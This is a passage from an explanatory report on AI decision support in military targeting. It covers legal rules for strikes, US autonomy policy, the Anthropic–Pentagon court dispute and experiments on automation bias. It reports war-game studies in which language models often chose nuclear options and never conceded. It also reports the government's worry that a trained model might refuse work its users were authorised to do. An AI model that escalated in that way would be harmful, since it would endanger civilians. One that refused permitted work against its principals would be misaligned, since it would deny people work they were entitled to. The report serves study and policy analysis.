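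Adding two sentences to the question, one about a threat to the country's survival and one about a possible strategic nuclear strike, increased GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear options by 4 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 8. It had no significant effect on five of the eight models. The country in the question made a larger difference. Averaged over all the models, the rate was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias.

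In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated crises lasting 329 turns in all. The models could choose from 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. None of the models ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

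Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Targeting also involves deadlines, because parked trucks may drive away. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the difference. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened because the game simulates accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

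These percentages shouldn't be applied to the tankers, because the models were playing heads of government, not proposing what to do about vehicles on a road. Payne's simulation also awards victory partly for holding territory, which may discourage concessions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, so they can't tell from their results whether the models were more aggressive than people. They cite an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models playing a US–China war game could be more aggressive than national security experts.

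Neither test included Grok, and a version of ChatGPT with military instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from GPT-5.2. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system in the form its users will have.

Their test also left out asking for more information, the option that matters most for the tankers. When they repeated a small sample of the crisis questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the subjects tested, models that rejected the list mostly combined the existing options or attached conditions to them. A fixed list can therefore make a model appear to favor one response more strongly than it would if it could write its own.

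The finding that answers change between runs is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how aggressive people would be. How much the answers change depends on the subject. On whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, all five answers matched 99 percent of the time. These tests don't show how stable a model's advice about the tankers would be, but an officer could ask the same question five times in a few minutes. If the answers differed, the officer would have good reason to distrust the advice, but even five identical answers could share a mistake, such as accepting the label "military refuelling point" from the request.

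## What the law and military rules require before a strike

A ranking of weapons is useful only if an attack on the tankers would be lawful. Under international humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight, that judgement belongs to the people who plan, approve and carry out the attack. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by it, according to the official text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010).

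The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Iran and Israel are not parties either. Most of its rules on attacks still bind them as custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law. According to the ICRC's legal casebook, these rules are in both the treaty and custom, and the customary versions also cover civil wars.

### Four questions about the tankers

| Question | What it means for the tankers | What imagery can help to show | What needs other evidence |
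|---|---|---|---|
| Are they a military objective? (Article 52) | Do the trucks help the enemy fight, and would destroying them now bring a definite advantage? | Army vehicles taking fuel; trips to and from a base | Cargo, customer, orders and destination |
| Is there doubt? (Articles 50 and 52) | Could these be commercial trucks with civilian drivers? | Whether the trucks are a military or a commercial model | Who employs the drivers; what similar groups turned out to be |
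| What feasible checks remain? (Article 57) | Could anyone find out more before the trucks leave? | Whether the trucks are still there and what people are doing | Delivery records, intercepted calls, people on the ground |
| Would civilian harm be excessive? (Articles 51 and 57) | Whom could the blast and the burning fuel reach? | Houses, other vehicles and people in the open | People inside cabs and buildings; the military value of the fuel |

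Imagery is most useful for the last two questions and least useful for the first, which the label "military refuelling point" appears to answer.

### When a fuel truck is a lawful target

Article 52 requires that a target make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and that destroying it offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An army's fuel truck meets the first condition by its nature. A haulage firm's truck meets it by its use if it is carrying diesel to an armoured brigade, and by its purpose if the army has hired it to do so tomorrow.

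A fuel truck is a civilian object when it supplies only a town's filling stations, even if it supplied a brigade last month. If it supplies both on one trip, the military use can make it a lawful target, but the commander still has to consider the harm to civilians. Trucks carrying drinking water have extra protection under Article 54 of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits attacks meant to deprive civilians of supplies they need to survive.

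Governments disagree about whether smuggled fuel is a lawful target. The United States treats objects that help an enemy sustain a war as military targets, including oil that the enemy sells to pay for fighting. It struck Islamic State's oil trucks on this basis. The Red Cross and many governments consider the link between such income and military action too remote to justify an attack. An American commander could therefore consider a smuggler's tanker a lawful target while an ally in the same operation considers it a civilian truck.

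A soldier driving a fuel truck is generally a lawful target, but a civilian driver is protected from direct attack except while taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, driving ammunition to an active firing position counts as direct participation, but driving it from a factory to a port does not. By analogy, a civilian who refuels tanks during a battle may lose protection, while one who delivers diesel to a depot far behind the front probably keeps it. An attack on the depot driver's truck could still be lawful, but the commander would have to count the driver's expected death as civilian harm.

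### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether an object normally used for civilian purposes is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The treaty gives places of worship, homes and schools as examples. An ordinary commercial tanker seems to fit the rule too, though a military model would not. Article 50 sets a similar presumption for people.

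The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. When it ratified the treaty, Britain declared that only substantial doubt counts and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

For years the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no such presumption. A July 2023 revision brought the manual closer to the treaty by requiring commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. But the treaty's presumption holds for as long as there is doubt, whereas the manual's ends once the information points to a military objective.

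This could matter in the earlier invented example, where escorted tankers on a supply road had a 68 percent chance of being a refuelling point. An American officer might conclude in good faith that the available information indicates a military objective. A lawyer applying the treaty could answer that about a one-in-three chance of killing a haulage firm's drivers counts as "doubt". Both would probably reject a strike based only on twelve tankers and a nearby front line.

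### What checks are feasible

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Many states define "feasible" as what is practically possible given the military and humanitarian circumstances. Diakonia's *IHL Principle of Precautions in Attack* notes that Rule 15 of the Red Cross study of customary law contains the same general duty to take precautions.

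What counts as feasible depends on the situation. A closer look is feasible if a drone is ten minutes away and the drivers are asleep, but it may not be if the only drone is protecting troops under fire. Opening the original image, and not just reading the software's one-sentence summary, takes almost no time, so skipping that check would be hard to justify. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a page from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, adds that the law requires more care as the risk to civilians rises.

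Queguiner argues that these are clear standards of conduct even though their wording is flexible, and that the wording is flexible because mistakes are inevitable. A mistaken strike is therefore not automatically a violation. An investigator would ask what the officer knew, what the officer could have found out, and whether the decision was reasonable given both. What the officer knew would include a language model's interpretation, but also any warning about the model's error rate.

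The duty also continues after approval. A speaker at a 2021 round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law explained that it usually applies until the attack, and sometimes during it, to anyone with the authority and practical ability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only above a specific level of command, but the speaker saw no reason to read that limit into the treaty. A drone operator who sees a family walk up to the tankers can't leave the problem to the commander who approved the strike an hour earlier.

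Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon. The rocket launcher in the earlier ranking could reach the tanker trucks first, but its rockets can't be diverted in flight. The operator of a laser-guided missile can often steer it away in the last seconds. If both weapons would destroy them, the law may require the missile even though it would arrive later.

Finally, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison. Destroying the only fuel for an armoured attack due that night could justify more risk to civilians than destroying a small part of a large reserve. No detector can measure the difference, because the value of the fuel depends on the enemy's plans and other supplies.

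### The US steps before a strike

US forces turn these duties into a series of checks. The first is positive identification, a standard of reasonable certainty set by the 2003 rules of engagement for American troops in Iraq. US air-defence doctrine uses the same term more narrowly, for recognising an object from its physical characteristics. In that sense, someone could "positively identify" twelve tanker trucks without knowing whom they supply, so a commander who receives a report of positive identification should ask which meaning the sender intended.

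Staff then compare the location with the no-strike list, a database of protected places such as hospitals, schools and water plants. A separate restricted list holds lawful targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions. These lists work best for buildings such as depots and pumping stations. A haulage firm's trucks in a lay-by almost certainly won't be on them. Entries can also be missing or out of date. According to the preliminary military assessment that Klare describes, US maps did not show a school's conversion to civilian use before the strike on Minab in Iran.

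The next step is to estimate civilian harm. A 2009 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which later became public, reduces the process to five questions:

1. Can the user positively identify the object?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon or method reduce the harm and still achieve the aim?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably injure or kill?
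5. Is that harm excessive, and does a higher commander need to decide?

The estimate uses weapon data and assumptions about how many people are in different kinds of building by day and by night. According to the instruction, the method does not account for secondary explosions, such as those from stored fuel, or for people passing through. Those are two of the main dangers in attacking tankers beside a public road, so a low official estimate would need to be corrected using judgement and, ideally, live video.

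Before firing, the unit should confirm that the target is still there and that nothing important has changed. If the target is a group of moving trucks, the unit also has to confirm that they are the same ones. Fresh imagery is well suited to both checks, but it can't correct a wrong conclusion about what the trucks were doing. No written procedure can settle whether people will carry out these checks carefully when software supplies the answer.

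### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and last published a revision in January 2023. The policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

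The directive requires developers of an autonomous weapon to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. It does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported when the revision came out. It also does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the earlier version.

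Software that labels the tankers and ranks a rocket launcher first may fall outside these rules. It has no munition, so it is arguably not a weapon system. Even if the software and the launcher count as one system, an officer still selects the target, which makes the system semi-autonomous and generally exempt from the senior review. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous system may automate finding possible targets, drawing an operator's attention to them and setting priorities, among other functions.

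This classification depends much more on whether a person selects the target than on how they do it. The system stays in the same category whether an officer studies the tankers for an hour or accepts the proposal after five seconds. The directive's wording about "appropriate" judgement might rule out the five-second decision, but the directive sets no minimum review time and doesn't list what evidence to review.

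CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software connecting detection to attack should count as a weapon system. That would extend formal review to the step where a mistaken interpretation enters the targeting process. Unless the definition were narrow, review could also cover ordinary databases and map displays. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms instead, because people already use "autonomous", "semi-autonomous" and "agentic" as if they meant the same thing.

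President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the 2023 version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide.

### What the Red Cross and governments want from decision support

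In April 2025 the Red Cross sent the UN Secretary-General its recommendations on military AI. It accepted that decision-support software can provide useful information, but argued that humans must make the judgements the law requires. The software should support their reasoning, it said, without replacing it. In the tanker example, an officer could use the model's explanation as a lead but would have to decide personally whether the trucks were a military objective.

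Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a person to perform it, so a machine that did it as well as a person, or better, would comply. But the article refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and its drafters surely meant people. Even if the lawyers are right, current systems would struggle to meet that standard, because the best model on the RRS-10K benchmark was often wrong about what a facility was for.

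US policy promotes faster adoption of AI, but NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and consistent with the law, and makes commanders accountable for meeting these obligations. The memo explicitly lists censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance as abuses but sets no specific limit on recommending targets. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses this policy, which places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

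The memo also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject and "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes a framework that barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw it. The White House ordered a replacement policy within 90 days and common testing methods within 120, although some of this may stay classified. If the replacement drops the rule on casualty estimates, the public will lose one of the few US safeguards written specifically for this kind of software.

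The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though it is not legally binding. It covers decision support as well as weapons, and calls for training so that users understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Governments have since found it harder to agree. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed principles that included human responsibility, risk assessment and testing. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. These principles are also voluntary, so they are mainly useful as a standard that allies could cite when questioning a shared system such as NATO's version of Maven.

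### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who may set limits beyond those in the law. Anthropic says the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, then demanded in September that the model be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's claim that it then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

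The limit on autonomous weapons applied to systems that attack without a human decision. It would not clearly have stopped Claude from explaining the tankers or proposing a strike for an officer to approve. Therefore, neither side's contract terms would have addressed the risk of a confident but wrong interpretation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that elected leaders and commanders, acting within the law, should decide how to use the tools they buy. It also feared depending on a model that its maker had trained to refuse some tasks. The law leaves room for this disagreement because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so "all lawful uses" could include them.

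The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases. It could have ended the contract and bought another model instead.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Law used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | That of an "adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Ruling | Label unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Label upheld by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
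| What followed | A permanent injunction against the label | A request for the full court to rehear the case |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". Judge Rita Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, quotes her ruling.

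The appeals court in Washington applied the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, they also held that restrictions built in during training could be a risk even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The department had skipped required steps before imposing the label, but the majority considered the error harmless.

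Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions. Her objection has some force, since a supplier that announces a limit in advance lets the buyer plan around it, which a saboteur would not. The majority's worry is also partly reasonable, because nobody can predict every case in which a trained model will refuse. Anthropic also saw a contradiction in the department calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

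The D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts but does not bar other federal agencies from using them. The White House has meanwhile made the Pentagon's view general policy. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its principles. One of these principles is that no supplier may be able to block or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year.

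Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October 2026, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision.

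## Whether human review catches the errors

A careful reviewer could catch many of the mistakes described so far, such as a detector marking a shed as a truck or a language model inventing an armoured brigade. The law leaves that job to people, but most published evidence on how well they do it comes from students and volunteers rather than working targeting cells.

### What the reviewer sees and decides

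On the Maven screen, a reviewer can examine each boxed detection and open other sources on the same map. CSIS says analysts remain responsible for validating the software's labels and that the platform lets them do this quickly. According to Probasco, the software then passes the case from the analysts to a decision-maker, to a firing unit, and back to analysts who assess the damage.

For the tankers, the first reviewer might see twelve boxes, a confidence score, the label "possible military refuelling point" and a note about the nearby front line. The reviewer can accept or reject the label, which may take only a click, or ask for more evidence, which means finding a drone, waiting for it and coming back to the case later. A busy reviewer therefore has a reason not to ask.

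"Accept" can also mean two different things:

| | The object is a tanker truck | The truck may be attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | The original image at full detail | Cargo, customer, orders and people nearby |
| Who can usually judge it | An imagery analyst | A commander with intelligence and legal advice |
| Time needed | Seconds or minutes | Minutes to days |

An analyst may accept the label after checking only that the boxes contain trucks. A commander who sees a "validated" target may then believe that someone also checked whom the trucks supply. In the 2020 exercise that OODA Loop recounts, soldiers correctly confirmed that the object was a tank, but it was a decommissioned tank on their own base, which they would have had no reason to attack in a war.

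Some reviewers can't open all the evidence. Probasco writes that the platform restricts data and changes the screen according to a user's role and clearance. This lets allies work on one system, but it could hide the source that would reveal a mistake. Rozouvan reports that in trials of Palantir's software, a soldier on the ground used a phone or tablet to approve a target and pass it on. A phone can show a close crop of the tankers but has little room for the fuel depot or the village around them.

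Reviewers also concentrate on what the software has marked. NGA receives millions of detections a day, according to MeriTalk. At 45 seconds each, reviewing one million would take about 1,560 people a full eight-hour shift, so nobody can also search all the unmarked ground by hand. If the detector misses a driver asleep beside a truck, the reviewer has no box to check and has to notice the driver unaided.

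### Forty-five seconds per target

An officer in the 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg's Katrina Manson for a February 2024 article that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. If he also rejected some targets, he spent less time on each.

This is one officer's estimate of his best pace. He may have saved some of the time by no longer having to fetch data from other systems, in which case he could be examining each image for as long as before. But he can't send a drone or phone a water authority in 45 seconds, so any such check has to happen before the case reaches him.

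The example below shows how the pace of review could affect errors. It assumes that one nomination in five is wrong, that reviewers catch 80 percent of errors at the slow pace and 50 percent at the fast one, and that they never reject a correct nomination. The catch rates are invented, because no armed force appears to have published real ones.

| | 30 an hour | 80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time per target | 2 minutes | 45 seconds |
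| Wrong nominations | 6 | 16 |
| Errors caught (assumed) | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong approvals per hour | 1.2 | 8 |
| Correct approvals per hour | 24 | 64 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 5% | 11% |

Wrong approvals rise nearly sevenfold, from 1.2 to 8 an hour, while correct ones rise less than threefold. If reviewers still caught 80 percent of errors at the faster pace, they would wrongly approve 3.2 targets an hour. The extra volume therefore accounts for 2 of the 6.8 additional wrong approvals, and less careful checking for the other 4.8. To keep wrong approvals at 1.2 an hour while reviewing 80 targets an hour, reviewers would have to catch 92.5 percent of errors.

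### Experiments on following wrong advice

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can persist even when other information contradicts the system. The best-known military example involves the Patriot air-defence system, which killed three people in two accidents in 2003. An automated aid misidentified the aircraft involved, and the crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

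Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment on the subject, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

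In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

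That may be true, but switching isn't always a mistake, since half of the advice was correct. The participants were also poor at the task, getting an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so the result is a weak guide to how trained analysts would behave.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had also attended university and were no older than 25. When AI advice was wrong in the easier rounds, the researchers' model estimates that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent. (The raw figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are lower because they are shares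 of a total that also includes rounds with correct advice.)

This is encouraging for armies, although the cause is uncertain. The cadets got 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. They also knew more about AI and took the test in 2025, three years after the public. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but acknowledge that they can't prove military training made the difference.

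The cadets were also more likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as well tested. They did so in 8.5 percent of rounds when its description mentioned "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being trained. The advice was no more accurate in the first case, although Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of well-judged trust. An officer who relies on a supplier's claim of "over 90 percent accuracy" could make the same mistake as the cadets.

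Civilian volunteers in another experiment were much easier to sway. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Merced, asked people to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone mission, then had a robot comment on their choices. About two thirds of participants changed their minds when the robot disagreed, although its advice was random. They were less likely to switch if they had first identified the target as a civilian, according to the Houston Herald. That suggests some caution about killing, but the participants were ordinary volunteers who saw each target only briefly.

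Experience may not be reliable protection either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss a problem the automation hadn't flagged.

### Experiments on ignoring good advice

People can also distrust software that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew, under stress, rejected that identification. The US Navy's investigation found, more narrowly, that the system's data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

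The published results of the West Point experiment probably greatly overstate how often people rejected correct AI advice. The reported rate is about 45 percent for both cadets and the public, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than automation bias. Each cadet did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or roughly 520 rounds across all cadets. The published percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

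*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, provides better evidence of distrust. It tested a close replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

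This is by far the largest of these experiments with military personnel, and it is evidence against the idea that soldiers accept whatever a computer recommends. But their aversion to recommendations doesn't show that they can tell the wrong ones from the right ones. A reviewer who rejects half of all recommendations at random will stop half of the wrong strikes and half of the right ones.

The result also seems to conflict with reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, a system that lists suspected fighters, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. Participants in an experiment also know that someone is watching, and they have no backlog or commander rushing them. If a commander orders staff to accept every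 nomination above a certain score, the staff's doubts about algorithms will make little difference.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues found that AI labels had no significant effect on Australian trainee officers' decisions to shoot or hold fire. The trainees played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each filmed scene, a person appeared with either a weapon or a harmless object, and the label was correct, incorrect or absent. The result was the same for the 54 people who saw clear footage and the 27 who saw blurred footage, although a group of 27 is small enough to hide a moderate effect.

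The trainees often misjudged what they saw, and they usually remained confident when they were wrong. In one series of clear clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 percent when the person held a rifle and 32 percent when the person held an unusually shaped camera. Most participants shot the person with the camera. An analyst looking at a tanker 40 pixels long has much less visual detail than someone watching a film of a person, and may rely on the label more.

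In the study closest to the tanker case, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) gave 12 expert analysts of radar images software that suggested targets, and varied its reliability. When the software was more reliable, the analysts found more real targets but also reported more false ones. Setter and colleagues conclude that the software affected how readily the analysts reported a target, not how well they could tell targets from other objects. The sample is small and the study is old, but the result is worrying because it suggests that reviewers become less cautious about reporting targets as software improves.

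Kahn and colleagues cite a review that also found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. None of the aircraft experiments tested this, because half the advice participants received was wrong. A reviewer checking detections at an army depot, where 96 percent are correct, might accept more than 20 correct detections before each incorrect one.

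### Why a second look may add little

Suppose a second person reviews every target in the faster example, where 16 nominations an hour are wrong and each reviewer catches half. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, 4 wrong nominations an hour get through. If both miss the same ones, 8 get through, as many as with one reviewer.

Two people who review the same image will often miss the same errors, as two similar detectors do, and both also see the detector's box and label. A second look can still catch a lapse of attention, such as overlooking a shed among trucks, but it can't supply a fact that the image doesn't contain.

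A database entry can't independently confirm the first analyst's reading of an image if that analyst made the entry from the same image. The second analyst may still take it as confirmation unless the entry shows its source.

Adding a second person to the tanker review may help less than expected if both reviewers defer to the software. The Modern War Institute describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used either paper checklists or electronic ones with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less before deciding than crews with paper ones.

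Professional radiologists made a related mistake in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). They treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, and also gave the AI's prediction too little weight. As a result, AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but contextual information, which the AI may not have, did. For the tankers, such information could be a delivery schedule from the water authority, which would probably help a reviewer more than a second model's prediction from the image.

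In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that the agency had begun to distribute intelligence products made without human involvement, in a template that identifies them as machine-generated. The agency has not published an error rate for them. Readers of the original product can see the label, but if an analyst copies a line into another report without it, a later reader may take that line for a colleague's assessment.

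MeriTalk reports that NGA was starting to train commercial models on the agency's own past reporting. This could teach a model the agency's vocabulary and standards, but also its old mistakes, such as an error about a particular depot. An analyst who checked the model's answer about that depot against the same files would find that they matched, and could miss the error.

### Remedies

One remedy is to have the reviewer record what an unmarked crop of the image shows before seeing the software's label. Participants in both aircraft experiments likewise gave an answer before they received advice. This may partly explain the cadets' low error rate, and people who see the box and the image together, as on the Maven screen, could do worse.

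Hiding the label takes extra time, and reviewers will guess that a crop is on their screen because the software found something. Mixing in some crops without detections would make that guess less reliable and give reviewers a chance to find vehicles that the detector missed.

A reviewer who correctly identifies the trucks may still accept the wrong reason for their presence. The screen could therefore list "water distribution" and "drivers' lunch stop" beside "military refuelling point", with the evidence that would distinguish them. However, a language model could write two weak alternatives that make its top-ranked explanation look stronger. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the best designs prompted people to verify an output independently, while simplistic or demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust. The explanations in *Black Box Warfare* made people more willing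 to accept the algorithm, which helps only when the algorithm is right.

Requiring a second source before a strike is probably the strongest safeguard, provided that the second source could reveal errors that the first would not. Drone video, a patrol's report or delivery records would qualify. Getting a second source takes time and resources, and commanders would need an exception for troops under fire. That exception could easily become routine during heavy fighting.

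Armies could also plant known errors among the real nominations, as airport security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. This keeps reviewers alert when real errors are rare and shows how many they catch. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 67 and 89 percent. Even that rough range would be more useful than the assumed rates in the example above.

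Planting a false target in a live system is dangerous because the software must withdraw it before it can reach a firing unit, so exercises are a safer place to start. Planted errors would show how often reviewers notice when the AI is wrong. The 18th Airborne Corps already holds checks every 90 days, called "1,000 decisions an hour", to deal with inaccuracies, according to AFCEA. In 2024 one of the corps' generals gave Maven a grade of "C" and warned that AI "could lead you to the wrong conclusion".

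A written reason for each approval would help investigators more than it would help the reviewer. The officer could record the evidence for the target, the best alternative explanation, and whether software nominated it. With such records, US Central Command could have answered Airwars when it asked whether AI had assisted a particular strike. But typing for 15 seconds would use a third of the officer's 45 seconds, and people in a hurry tend to paste the same sentence every time. The records would be of little use unless someone regularly compared a sample of them with the original images and with what the strikes hit.

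### Whether automation frees time for judgement

Supporters argue that software gives analysts more time to think. CSIS points out that software can now do much of the routine counting, and the data gathering that once took most of analysts' time. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* (Lopez), Susan Kalweit, NGA's director of analysis, says that analysts may spend half their time on familiar activity at familiar places. She wants them to spend that time finding unfamiliar activity and working out what it means. Probasco notes that the older manual process also left many opportunities for error.

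This is a good argument for intelligence analysis, where an agency can use the saved hours for harder questions. In targeting, commanders may use them to process more targets. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson as saying that Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson also says that the ability to verify or cross-check them is "quietly eroding". CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that human judgement risks becoming a procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

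Even with 5,000 targets a day, reviewers could look carefully at each image. Two minutes per target would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, compared with about 8 people at 45 seconds each, and the US military could easily find the additional 13. Checking what the vehicles are for is much harder. An hour of drone video for each target would require more than 200 drones in the air around the clock. A force that attacks at this pace will therefore have to rely on existing intelligence for most targets, and the review can't be better than that intelligence.

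Using AI to save time may also weaken analysts' skills. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a task can become worse at doing it themselves. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, told the outlet's sister publication Defense One that people need to stay able to critique what AI shows them. An analyst who no longer searches raw images may be less able to recognise errors in the software's detections. Regular practice without the software would help, but would take up some of the time it saves.

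Faster targeting also lets an army find and attack more lawful targets, which even perfect review would not change. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) distinguishes this effect from how people respond to the systems' recommendations. Reviewers could reject every milk tanker mistaken for a fuel truck, and civilians could still suffer more harm if the army struck five times as many real fuel convoys near their homes.

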